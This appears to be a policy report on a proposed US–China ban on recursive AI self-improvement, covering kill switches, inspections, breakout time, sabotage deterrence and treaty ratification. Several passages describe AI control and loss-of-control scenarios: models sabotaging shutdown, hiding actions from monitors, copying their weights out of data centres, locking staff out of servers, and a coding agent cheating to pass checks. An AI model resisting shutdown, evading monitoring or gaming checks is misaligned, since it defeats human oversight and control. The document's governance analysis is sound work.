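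DHS could act only after a "covered incident", such as a model sabotaging a shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. A system that improved itself very quickly while doing what its developers intended would not trigger an order.

Another gap is that the bill excludes incidents during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws) and other structured tests. Broadband Breakfast points out that the OpenAI breach that prompted the bill began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. Drafters could specify that the exclusion ends as soon as a system gains access to anything outside its test environment.

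In other ways the bill is too broad. It defines loss of control as any case, outside tests, in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this includes a coding agent that cheats to make a customer's program pass its checks, and the company would have to report each case within 15 days. The narrower definition in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) would suit a treaty better. It covers situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic consequences.

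The bill covers systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, $100 million buys 40 million chip-hours, or about 6 × 10^25 operations at 40% of full speed. This is six times the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. If rental prices halved, developers could use twice as much compute before the bill applied. DHS would revise the definition every year, but a treaty should set the limit in operations so that cheaper chips do not loosen it.

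Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also fears that companies would meet the legal minimum and then stop competing on safety. He is probably right about the emergency orders, because DHS would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing one. His point about speed does not apply to the duty to build a switch, because a company could use its switch without waiting for an order.

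### Older laws and a real shutdown

California nearly adopted a shutdown duty in 2024. Its bill SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers, before training a large model, to be able to shut it down fully. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy the developer controlled. SB 1047 is a better basis for an RSI ban than Lieu's bill, because it covers a system before anyone outside the company has used it.

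SB 1047 would also have required operators of computing clusters to be able to shut down any resources that a customer was using to train an advanced model, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that it singled out large and expensive models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

The main laws now in force deal more with reporting and content than with stopping a runaway system. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU's AI Act will require "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, to have a stop button or something similar, but that duty does not apply yet. The Act also lets the European Commission order a company to withdraw a general-purpose model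 from the market. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to stop producing illegal content when they find it. The safety pledges AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul were voluntary (TechRound, *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful*).

Even without a kill-switch law, the United States has already forced a company to switch off its models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most powerful models (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The order relied on export-control law and applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by cutting off everyone. The models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

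So a government can very quickly stop a company from serving customers if the company cooperates. But the order, as Anthropic described it, did not bar American employees from using the models inside the company, where RSI would happen. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, says the cut-off also hurt people defending computer systems and angered Europeans. Officials who remember those effects may hesitate in a real emergency. Rasser wants proportionate steps short of shutdown, and the milder measures in Lieu's bill would provide some.

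### Where the switch could be

The table compares four levels at which someone could stop an AI system. The speeds are rough estimates, measured from the decision to act.

| Level | Who holds the switch | Speed | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a running model | The company running it | Seconds to minutes | Copies on computers the company does not control |
| Cutting off a data centre | The operator | Minutes to hours | Copies at other sites |
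| Disabling chips remotely | Whoever issues the chips' licences | Hours to weeks, depending on the licence | Older chips, and chips whose owner has removed the mechanism |
| National or joint halt | One or both governments | Hours to days | Secret sites and other countries |

Stopping a running model is the fastest option, but a powerful model runs on many computers at once, so there is "no single plug to pull" (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026). After the summer's incidents, OpenAI introduced an AI monitor that alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is a good rule because a dangerous system should not keep running just because an employee is confused or absent. OpenAI says the monitor would have alerted its security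 team more than a day before its models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

However, even a perfect kill switch can stop only the incidents that someone notices. Axios also describes tests of Anthropic's monitoring in which the company simulated 40 attacks and ran ten trials. The monitors never caught 20 of the attacks and caught only eight in every trial. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the results do not measure how often monitoring would fail in ordinary use.

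Some kill switches cut off an agent's access to a company's systems. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the passwords and other credentials an agent uses. An operator can stop one request, one agent or the customer's whole account. MuleSoft says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That may be true of credentials the customer issued, but OpenAI's models used stolen ones in the Hugging Face attack.

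A data centre's operator can cut its network links, its power or both. Cutting the links stops an AI system from acting on the outside world, but the system can keep running. Cutting the power stops it completely, along with the work of every other customer in the building. A utility might not be able to shut down a data centre by itself, because data centres have backup batteries and generators. The operator's controls need to be separate from the computers they shut down. Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a hypothetical rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the staff. Someone could still stop it with a manual breaker that has no network connection.

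Remote control of chips would require new hardware. Axios reports that in 2024 CNAS proposed chips that run only with a valid "operating license". The technology news site Slashdot described a similar idea from the same year, in which a small processor on each chip would hold a digital certificate that a regulator renewed periodically. If the certificate lapsed, the chip would stop or slow down. Versions of the technology exist, but according to CNAS they are not yet secure against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

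The speed of this switch depends on how often the licence must be renewed. If a licence lasts 30 days, 1,000 H100s could perform about 10^24 operations before they stopped, which is the MIRI draft's limit for a whole training run. With a one-day licence, they could perform only about 3.5 × 10^22. But with a licence that short, anyone who disabled the licensing system for a day would switch off every chip that depended on it, including those running hospital software.

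In a national halt, a government would combine these tools, ordering companies to stop models and close data centres. In advance, officials would need an up-to-date list of sites and the authority to give orders at any hour, and operators would need a way to confirm that an order was genuine. The chip register that the MIRI draft proposes would supply the list.

If none of this worked and a rogue AI spread around the world, the remaining options would be terrible. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, examines three. The first is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth to create an electromagnetic pulse that destroys electronics. The second is to shut down the internet, which consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. The third is to build specialised AI to hunt down the rogue one, which could itself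 go wrong. A country could in principle try any of these without other countries' consent, but a nuclear explosion above another country could easily start a war.

### Copies that no switch can recall

None of these switches can shut down copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A kill switch on DeepSeek's own servers, for example, would not affect those copies. SB 1047 therefore limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. At the December hearing, Khanna complained that people can download Chinese models freely and that those models have fewer safeguards, according to EdexLive's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI*.

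An escaped or stolen copy presents the same problem. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, a one-terabyte model can leave a data centre in about 13 minutes, less than half the time OpenAI gives its staff to rule out a false alarm. If the laboratory limits outgoing traffic to 100 megabits a second, the same transfer takes about 22 hours, so the limit could help as much as a faster kill switch.

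The stolen copy would then need chips to run on. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold the file. The MIRI draft would leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and a government could find such a group only by luck, a tip or signs of what the model was doing. Licensed chips would help if the copy was running on them, but an authority that did not know which chips to disable would have to disable them all.

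Gruetzemacher separates incidents where regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those where it would be impossible. He argues that governments need to prepare for the impossible cases by investing in advance to reduce the number of systems a rogue AI could attack. For example, power grids and hospitals could keep working versions of their equipment that do not depend on the internet. This preparation also helps against open-weight models, since it doesn't require anyone to find the copy of the model that is out of control.

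### When another country holds the switch

If one state can trigger a kill switch in another state's AI systems, it could also use that switch as a weapon. In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors (hidden means of access) in the H20, a chip designed for sale in China in compliance with American export controls. The regulator cited claims by American experts that Nvidia already had the technology to track its chips and shut them down remotely. American lawmakers had also proposed requiring exported chips to report their location.

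Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and should not have them. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building them in would give hackers and hostile governments a permanent weakness to exploit and undermine trust in American technology. Nvidia had a commercial interest in opposing them, but the security argument is sound, because anyone who steals the key to a kill switch can use it.

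The dispute suggests that Beijing would be very reluctant to accept remotely controlled American chips. In a crisis over Taiwan, Washington could threaten to turn off a large part of China's computing power, and the switch would give it leverage even if it were never used. The shutdown of Anthropic's models was a mild example of the same problem, since European customers lost access because of a decision they had no say in.

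The simplest solution is for each state to control the kill switches for its own systems. China could issue the licences for chips in China, and the United States for chips on its territory. Neither could then disable the other's chips, but each would have to trust the other to act in an emergency, and a government secretly running a banned project would have no reason to switch it off.

A joint switch could let either government halt AI systems in both countries, or it could require both to agree. Suppose each government has an 80% chance of recognising a real emergency in time and a 5% chance each year of wanting to use the switch for a bad reason, and that their decisions are independent.

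| Rule | Chance of stopping a real emergency | Chance of misuse in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Either government can act | 96% | 9.75% |
| Both must agree | 64% | 0.25% |

These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate a real trade-off. Letting either government act alone makes the switch more reliable but much more dangerous, while requiring both to agree makes it safer but lets one hesitant leader block it. Scher and colleagues explain that in the MIRI draft, an Executive Council initially made up of the United States and China decides by unanimous consensus. That rule is reasonable for budgets and inspections but would be risky in an emergency that might last only hours.

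The best compromise is probably for each country to control its own kill switches but have a duty to use them. The treaty could list the events that oblige a government to halt a system, such as a frontier model copying itself to outside computers. Inspectors from the other country could then check power readings and network traffic to confirm that the data centre had stopped, without needing any control over it.

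### Testing the switch

A company that has never used its kill switch cannot be sure that it works. Regulators could order unannounced drills and measure how long the company took to notice the alarm, reach someone with authority and stop every copy of the model. They should also test whether the company can restart safely, because a company that expects a shutdown to ruin its systems will delay it. Most drills could use a small part of a data centre, with customers moved to an earlier model.

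Regulators would need many drills to show that a kill switch is reliable. A switch that fails one time in ten still has about a 4% chance of passing 30 independent drills in a row (0.9^30), so 30 straight successes are enough to conclude with about 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300. Frequent small drills are therefore more informative than one big exercise a year. But drills mainly test equipment and staff, because a model that cooperates in a drill might resist a real shutdown.

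Leaders need practice too. In an exercise for RAND's *Infinite Potential* platform, participants acted as senior members of the US National Security Council responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found it especially important to work out who was responsible, since this would shape the international response. The United States and China could run a similar exercise together, starting with an imaginary company in a third country so that neither side had to reveal how it would respond to an attack from the other.

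### Incident notices and hotlines

If AI agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company's computers, Beijing might reasonably think the US government had attacked it. A prompt notice could prevent retaliation and help the power company defend itself. The notice should cover which model was involved, what it had accessed, whether any copies had escaped and what the laboratory had done to stop it. It could leave out how the laboratory had trained the model.

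The 15-day reporting deadline in Lieu's bill is too slow for a suspected escape. If AI research ran at ten times today's pace, it would make about five months of progress, by today's standard, in 15 days. A treaty could require a first notice within an hour or two of a suspected escape, even if it contained little information, and a full report within 15 days. The bill would also have companies report only to DHS. It exempts their reports from freedom-of-information laws and does not provide for sharing them with another country, so a treaty would need its own rules for passing warnings between the two governments.

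A duty to report loss of control of an AI has a useful precedent in the nuclear industry. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until Swedish workers detected the radiation two days later. Within months, governments agreed on a convention that requires countries to immediately notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. An escaped AI could reach other countries far faster than the radiation did, and it might leave no obvious sign of where it came from.

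Companies and governments will be slow to report accidents if they expect punishment. Lieu's bill partly addresses this by having DHS consider voluntary disclosure when it sets a fine. A treaty could similarly count prompt notice as evidence of good faith and make concealing an incident a violation in itself. Inspectors would still have to investigate reported accidents, because a government could describe a deliberate experiment as an accident.

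The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, has proposed an "AI red phone" between Washington and Beijing for urgent safety concerns, and the two governments are due to set up an official channel for AI incidents. Such a line fails if one side declines to answer, as China's defence minister did in February 2023 when his American counterpart called after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. It would be better to connect technical staff who are on duty around the clock and test the line every week, because they could exchange facts while political leaders were still deciding whether to talk.

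### What a kill switch adds to a ban

A kill switch would mostly limit the damage from accidents at laboratories that are trying to comply. It would also make a ban easier to enforce at home, since a regulator that discovered an illegal training run could stop it immediately.

A kill switch cannot replace the ban, because someone has to decide to use it. If AI systems were improving themselves without obvious trouble, their developers would see better products and rising profits, and few would want to stop. Each new model might also be better than the last at avoiding detection, while more of the economy came to depend on it. By the time the danger was clear, a shutdown could be much harder and more expensive than a year earlier. A government that had chosen to cheat would not use its own switch.

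A ban would make a kill switch more likely to work. Officials would have fewer places to shut down because large training runs would be restricted to registered sites, and the models there would be less able to resist. A treaty could build on SB 1047 by requiring a laboratory to pass a shutdown drill, observed by inspectors from both countries, before it starts any large training run the treaty still allows.

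## Responding to a violation

An unexplained power reading at a data centre could mean a secret training run, a company breaking its own country's law or a faulty meter. The two governments need to find out which before either reacts, and before a violator could gain an irreversible lead.

### From suspicion to a finding

Under the MIRI draft, a country with a concern notifies the other, which must acknowledge this within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Scher and colleagues borrowed this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for the explanation, and they think even five may be too long.

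If the explanation is unconvincing, the accuser can ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection. The host must open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision. Until then, foreign officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both countries have to approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

Even if the council decided at once, six days could pass between the first notice and the inspectors' arrival. In that time, 1,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed could perform about 2 × 10^23 operations, a fifth of the draft's limit for one training run. Losing evidence is a bigger worry, because a laboratory can delete its logs in minutes or send a model out over a cable. Searching lorries, which makes sense at a chemical plant, would prevent neither. The treaty should require the accused site to preserve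 its records from the first notice. If the laboratory had already given inspectors hashes of its files, they could tell whether any had changed.

The council's consensus rule is a serious flaw because it lets either the United States or China block an inspection of its own sites and, presumably, a finding that it had broken the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused votes. With only two main parties, the simplest equivalent is a right to a fixed number of inspections on demand, as in New START.

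A technical panel could publish the inspectors' findings and let each government draw its own conclusion, but both governments would still need to trust the panel. Friedman makes this objection to Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a verified US–China deal, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He points out that even with monitoring equipment, the two sides still have to trust the standards of evidence and the bodies that settle disputes.

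The panel should also try to find out who was responsible. If a company cheated without its government's knowledge, that government could close the project and prosecute the people involved. Doing so quickly would be good evidence that it had not approved the project. If the government ran the project, the other country has to respond itself.

### The options and their costs

In the MIRI draft, the council can require extra monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend that members use sabotage or force. The table adds the option of resuming AI development. The speeds in the table are rough estimates.

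| Response | Time to take effect | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring | Days to weeks | Needs the violator's cooperation |
| Cutting off new chips | Months to years | Existing chips keep running; the violator may make its own |
| Sanctions | Months to years | Lost trade and probable retaliation |
| Resuming development | Months | Brings back the danger the treaty was meant to prevent |
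| Cyber sabotage | Days to months | May fail, spread or provoke retaliation |
| Military strike | Hours to days | Could start a war between nuclear powers |

A late declaration should lead to a correction and perhaps an extra inspection, while a secret frontier training run justifies a much stronger response. The treaty should specify in advance roughly how the parties will respond to each kind of violation. Otherwise, a government might ignore small violations because its only threats were too extreme to carry out.

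Sanctions have a mixed record. North Korea kept building nuclear weapons despite UN sanctions. China and the United States could each veto any Security Council resolution against itself. NIPP (2026), the policy institute that accuses Washington of tolerating treaty violations, argues that China has a history of using its national power to block the enforcement of trade agreements. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that material penalties for great powers would be minor unless they could switch off each other's chips. Reputation would then be the main reason to comply, but it would do little to restrain a government that expects to keep its project secret.

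International law generally lets a country suspend a two-party treaty after a serious breach by the other side, so it could resume development without anyone else's permission. But the threat to resume deters cheating only if it is believable. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which a country that catches its rival cheating can either restart its own programme or keep waiting. In the main example, restarting is worth the extra risk, so the threat works. In a more alarming scenario, a 36-month joint pause carries a 2.3% chance of catastrophe and an immediate race carries 80%. The leading country would then rather keep waiting even after catching its rival, and the rival would know this. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research has made a race less dangerous.

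Gan's percentages describe a scenario and are not forecasts, but they show a problem for the treaty's strongest supporters. The more dangerous these supporters think a race would be, the less believable it is that they would restart one in response to a violation.

A collapsed treaty could also leave the world worse off than no treaty. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that the race to superintelligence could then be much faster than it would have been without the deal. The proposed remedy is for each side to be able to destroy the other's computing power. Scher and colleagues mention ways to arrange this, including mutual kill switches and moving data centres to third countries, but left them out of their draft. An online critique of Plan A, *AI 2040*, objects that the plan describes this stalemate in detail but has no real procedures for making decisions.

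### When cheating pays

Suppose, as an illustration, that a country gains G if its secret project goes undetected and loses L if the other side catches it, both compared with keeping the treaty. If the chance of detection is p, cheating pays on average when

(1 − p) × G > p × L

A country that cheats can expect to lose more than it gains if the probability of being caught, p, exceeds G/(G + L), where G is the gain from undetected cheating and L is the loss from being caught. With G = 10 and L = 30, the threshold is 10/40, or 25%, so cheating would still bring an expected loss even if inspectors missed nearly three violations in four.

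In Gan's main example, deterring a country from cheating requires a similar chance of detection, about 32%. He points out that deterring a country is different from stopping it, because one that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

The required chance of detection rises quickly with the gain from cheating. If leaders believed that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the world, they might put G at 1,000. With L still at 30, inspectors would need a 97% chance of detection. If G were 10,000, they would need 99.7%. To lower the required chance to 25% with G at 1,000, the penalty would have to be 3,000, which is a hundred times the original and far larger than any trade sanction.

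Deterrence also depends on whether a country tempted to cheat expects the other to impose the penalty. If it sees only an even chance of that, the expected loss in the first example falls from 30 to 15, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 25% to 40%. A smaller penalty that a government would certainly impose can therefore deter better than a severe one that it probably would not.

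A treaty could be much easier to enforce if leaders believed that a self-improving system would escape everyone's control, including their own, because they would then have little to gain from building it first. Scher and colleagues call the incentives to cheat illusory for this reason. Modest inspections might be enough if both governments believed this, but if only one did, inspections would have to be nearly perfect to deter the other. The intelligence assessment Khanna requested, of how well Xi understands the risks, would therefore help determine how strict inspections need to be.

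### Breakout time and how often to look

Catching a cheat is useful only if there is still time to respond. Breakout time is the time between a country starting to cheat, or withdrawing, and gaining what the treaty forbids. Suppose the frontier normally gains 15 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index, and a lead of five points would be large enough to matter. A secret project with fewer chips and researchers might move at a quarter of the normal speed, or 3.75 points a year. It would then need 16 months to gain five points, compared with four months at full speed.

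Inspectors have to find the project early enough to leave time for the dispute procedure and the response. Suppose those take two months, and inspectors visit every month with a 50% chance of exposing the project each time. If a slow project starts just after a visit, inspectors can make 14 more visits while there is still time to act, and would almost certainly expose it. They can make only two such visits to a full-speed project, which gives them a 75% chance of exposing it. That is well above a requirement of 25%, but far below the 97% required if leaders believe the prize is decisive. To reach 97%, inspectors would need six visits instead of two, or about one every ten days.

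This calculation assumes that each visit gives inspectors a new chance to find the project, but they have no such chance if the project is at a secret site they never visit. The agencies looking for such sites would need to send any lead to inspectors within days.

If the self-improvement loop speeds itself up, breakout takes even less time. The table shows how long the project would need to gain five points if its pace stays constant or doubles at regular intervals.

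| Starting pace | Constant | Doubles every 4 months | Doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of normal | 16 months | 7.7 months | 5.4 months |
| Normal | 4 months | 3 months | 2.5 months |

Acceleration matters most for the slow project, which is the kind a cheat could hide most easily. It could also lead inspectors to overestimate how much time they have. A project that starts at a quarter of the normal pace and doubles its speed every two months gains only about 1.4 of its five points in the first half of the time. Inspectors who found it at that point and projected its past pace forward would think they had several more months than they did.

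Breakout time can shrink even while both countries obey the treaty. Gan imagines a follower six months behind a leader that has stopped. If the follower started cheating at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up, because much of its usual progress comes from the leader's discoveries and it would have fewer and fewer of them left to learn from. But he assumes that both countries keep adding chips, doubling their computing power every six months. A follower that started cheating a year into the pause would catch up in 8.6 months, so if inspectors took ten months to notice, it would already have overtaken the leader. One that started after two years would need only 5.7 months. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, even if it started cheating at the start of the pause.

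In Gan's main example, after about 19 months the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to about 32 months. These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, and in his scenario a follower that overtook the leader would still lose the race to the most advanced AI. But the mechanism is plausible. A treaty could counter it by limiting the growth of each country's chip stock as well as the size of training runs, or by tightening the inspection schedule every year.

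### Sabotage and force

The MIRI draft calls its last resort "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks on AI projects, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, a country would first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It would have to state publicly what it was attacking, why, and what would make it stop. It could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate against a justified attack or treat it as aggression.

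That promise would be very hard to keep. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a cyberweapon reportedly built by the United States and Israel that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and the two countries' air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but China and the United States both have them. The draft also relies on the right to self-defence in the UN Charter, but lawyers disagree on whether that right allows a country to strike first.

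Some strategists think the threat of sabotage could restrain both countries even without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain permanent dominance through it. Because each side knows this, neither would attempt to gain such dominance. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes escalating forms of such sabotage, from cyberattacks and corrupting a rival's models to destroying data centres or chip factories. This kind of deterrence would be stable only if each side could both see and sabotage the other's work.

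Critics doubt that the two countries could see enough of each other's AI work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, which Washington might mistake for a superintelligence project and attack. American spies might also miss a real breakthrough in algorithms. Senior American officials said that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised them in January 2025, even though its developers had announced their work openly. Spying closely enough to avoid these mistakes could also mean stealing the rival's methods, which would give each side another reason to hide its work.

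The other main criticism is that sabotage could escalate. A country that expects an attack as it nears superintelligence has a reason to attack first, and its rival can reason the same way. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that better security could make covert sabotage impossible. Deterrence would then depend entirely on threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies the key assumption that rivals can detect and interrupt some level of AI progress in time. If the self-improvement loop accelerated quickly, there might be no such level.

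Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could turn this impulse into stable deterrence. They are probably right that a government would consider sabotage if it believed its survival was at stake. This is also a reason to have a treaty alongside deterrence, because inspectors could show that a stockpile of chips was for a cloud service.

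Military force would be least effective against small violations, which are the hardest to detect. Neither government would risk a nuclear war over a few racks of chips running experiments, so the threat of force could at most deter large secret projects. Even if a missile destroyed a data centre, copies of the model and the algorithms may survive elsewhere.

### Leaving the treaty lawfully

Countries rarely sign arms-control treaties they can't leave. The MIRI draft has no end date but lets a member withdraw if extraordinary events jeopardise its supreme interests. A withdrawing member must give 12 months' notice and use that time to remove or disable all its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, under foreign supervision. If it then tries to build superintelligence, the remaining members may still attack its facilities.

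These terms would protect the remaining members, but they leave very little of the right to withdraw. A government that wanted to leave because it feared falling behind would be very unlikely to agree to destroy its chips first. It might cheat instead, or refuse to sign the treaty in the first place.

Finke suggests four months' notice for withdrawal, based on what might make a country want to leave. If a country outside the treaty started building a data centre that could match the members' largest permitted training run, members would need to be free to act by the time it was finished. The fastest comparable project so far took about four months. The proposed notice period is shorter than most, though about 28% of the 86 international agreements in one study had shorter ones.

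Four months is also the full-speed breakout time in the example above. This would matter if the withdrawing country had already been cheating and announced its withdrawal just before inspectors caught it. It would matter little if the country complied until the last day, because both countries could then restart together. To guard against such cheating, the treaty should keep all inspection rights in force during the notice period and let the other country suspend its obligations immediately if inspectors find a serious violation.

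If the treaty had no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would generally prevent a country from leaving unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implied it. But a country can sometimes withdraw after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. Finke thinks the most likely such change is a country outside the treaty gaining a realistic chance of overtaking its members. Clear withdrawal terms would reduce disputes like the one over North Korea. The UN does not recognise that country's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate.

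Finke prefers a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set conditions for relaxing the limits. A fixed date is easy to verify, but companies that expected the treaty to lapse could spend the final months preparing to race.

### Countries outside the treaty

Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would catch up within a couple of years, so the two countries would have to bring others in. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary of Plan A, the deal would also start with the United States and China and eventually include every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain.

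The main incentive to join would be access to AI chips, which the MIRI draft would deny to outsiders. Denying chips would work well against a country that imports all of them, but it would take effect slowly if the country already had a large stock. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would need to cooperate from the start, because their companies dominate the supply chain. Friedman criticises Plan A for treating Taiwan and other third parties as side issues when the whole deal depends on them.

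A treaty generally binds only its members, but the MIRI draft would let them sabotage or attack a superintelligence project in a country that refused to join. That country would see this as two great powers claiming the right to bomb it for research they had done themselves until recently. Offering it inspected access to advanced AI services would be cheaper and more likely to win its cooperation.

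Members could also cheat through countries outside the treaty. A Chinese or American company could hire researchers in one country to run experiments on chips in another. The MIRI draft tries to prevent this by forbidding members to fund, host or assist banned research anywhere. To enforce that rule, each government would have to monitor what its companies rent and whom they pay abroad, and share the records with the other government.

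## Getting Washington and Beijing to agree

Both governments must accept these rules before they can take effect. Approval is legally more complicated in the United States, because a president can make an agreement with China in several ways, each requiring a different level of support in Congress.

### Legal routes to an agreement

Only the president and his officials can negotiate for the United States. The Supreme Court wrote in *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936) that Congress is "powerless to invade" the field of negotiation. So if Congress passed a bill directing the State Department to negotiate, as Liccardo and Kiley want, a president could treat the direction as advice.

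| Form | American approval | What it could contain |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | A full ban with inspections |
| Agreement approved by law | A majority in each chamber and the president's signature | Much the same, though some senators would insist on a treaty |
| Executive agreement | The president alone, within his existing powers | A hotline, incident notices, meetings of experts |
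| Political commitment | The president alone | A joint statement of principles |

The first three are equally binding in international law, while a political commitment isn't binding at all. The three differ mainly in what they can do inside the United States. A president acting alone can promise to warn Beijing about an escaped model, but he can't make it a crime for Anthropic or OpenAI to let AI design its successor. The next president can also drop the agreement more easily. The Obama administration treated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a political commitment and never sent it to the Senate for approval as a treaty. Trump abandoned it in 2018.

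A Senate vote would give Beijing only limited protection against a later US withdrawal. Donald Trump left the INF Treaty in 2019 without asking the Senate. Jimmy Carter had ended the American defence treaty with Taiwan in the same way, and the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit by members of Congress who objected. The vote would mostly show that both parties supported the deal, which would make leaving it politically difficult.

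The president may not be able to agree to a ban on his own authority. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 requires either a treaty or a new law before he can commit the country to limit its armaments in a militarily significant way. It is unclear whether an AI model is an armament, but that would be easier to argue if the ban covered the Pentagon's models. An ordinary law has been used before. In 1972 both chambers of Congress approved the SALT I limits on missile launchers by joint resolution, while the limits on missile defences went to the Senate as a treaty.

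A treaty would probably also need an ordinary law, because American courts don't enforce most treaty obligations against companies until Congress writes them into statute. Congress can weaken a treaty in this process. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, one of its 28 conditions barred sending samples taken in the United States to foreign laboratories for analysis. The law implementing the convention also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. If Congress did the same to an AI treaty, Beijing would want an identical exemption, and both countries could then keep inspectors out of the places where cheating matters most.

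In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify important treaties. In practice it follows the Communist Party's leadership, so Xi's consent would be enough. But he would have to consider whether the US Congress would support a treaty the American president had signed.

### What the November elections changed

Democrats will control both chambers from 3 January. Speaker Johnson and Chairman Moolenaar, who have both argued against slowing down for China, will lose their power over the House's agenda. Khanna would be a natural choice to chair the select committee on China if the new House keeps it. He could then hold official hearings and compel witnesses to attend.

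A treaty would need up to 11 Republican votes in the Senate, the same number needed to override a veto. This is possible, since New START won 13 Republican votes in 2010, but that was a modest treaty that followed decades of similar ones. In 1999 the Senate rejected a ban on nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48, partly because opponents doubted that anyone could verify it. Opponents of an RSI ban would have better reason for the same doubt. An agreement approved by ordinary legislation would be easier, since Democrats would need only four Republican votes to end debate, but either route requires a president who wants a deal.

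The election also made chips a more difficult subject. The Republican defeat and the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive strengthened those who want a harder line on Beijing, and Washington then announced sweeping new restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Wu Xinbo, an expert on the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Global Times he thinks the result has not changed Trump's basic approach to China (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Global Times is a state newspaper, but Trump's behaviour since the election supports Wu's view.

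### What Washington says it wants

Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence exactly as it was. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that he resisted when Xi called for AI safeguards at the White House on 24 September. A few days later, he and leading technology companies signed a White House accord under which the companies would police themselves, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, so it creates no American rule that Washington could ask Beijing to match. Executive Order 14409 reflects the same preference for voluntary measures, since it rules out mandatory licensing before release. The order isn't much of a legal obstacle to a treaty, because Trump could revoke it with a signature.

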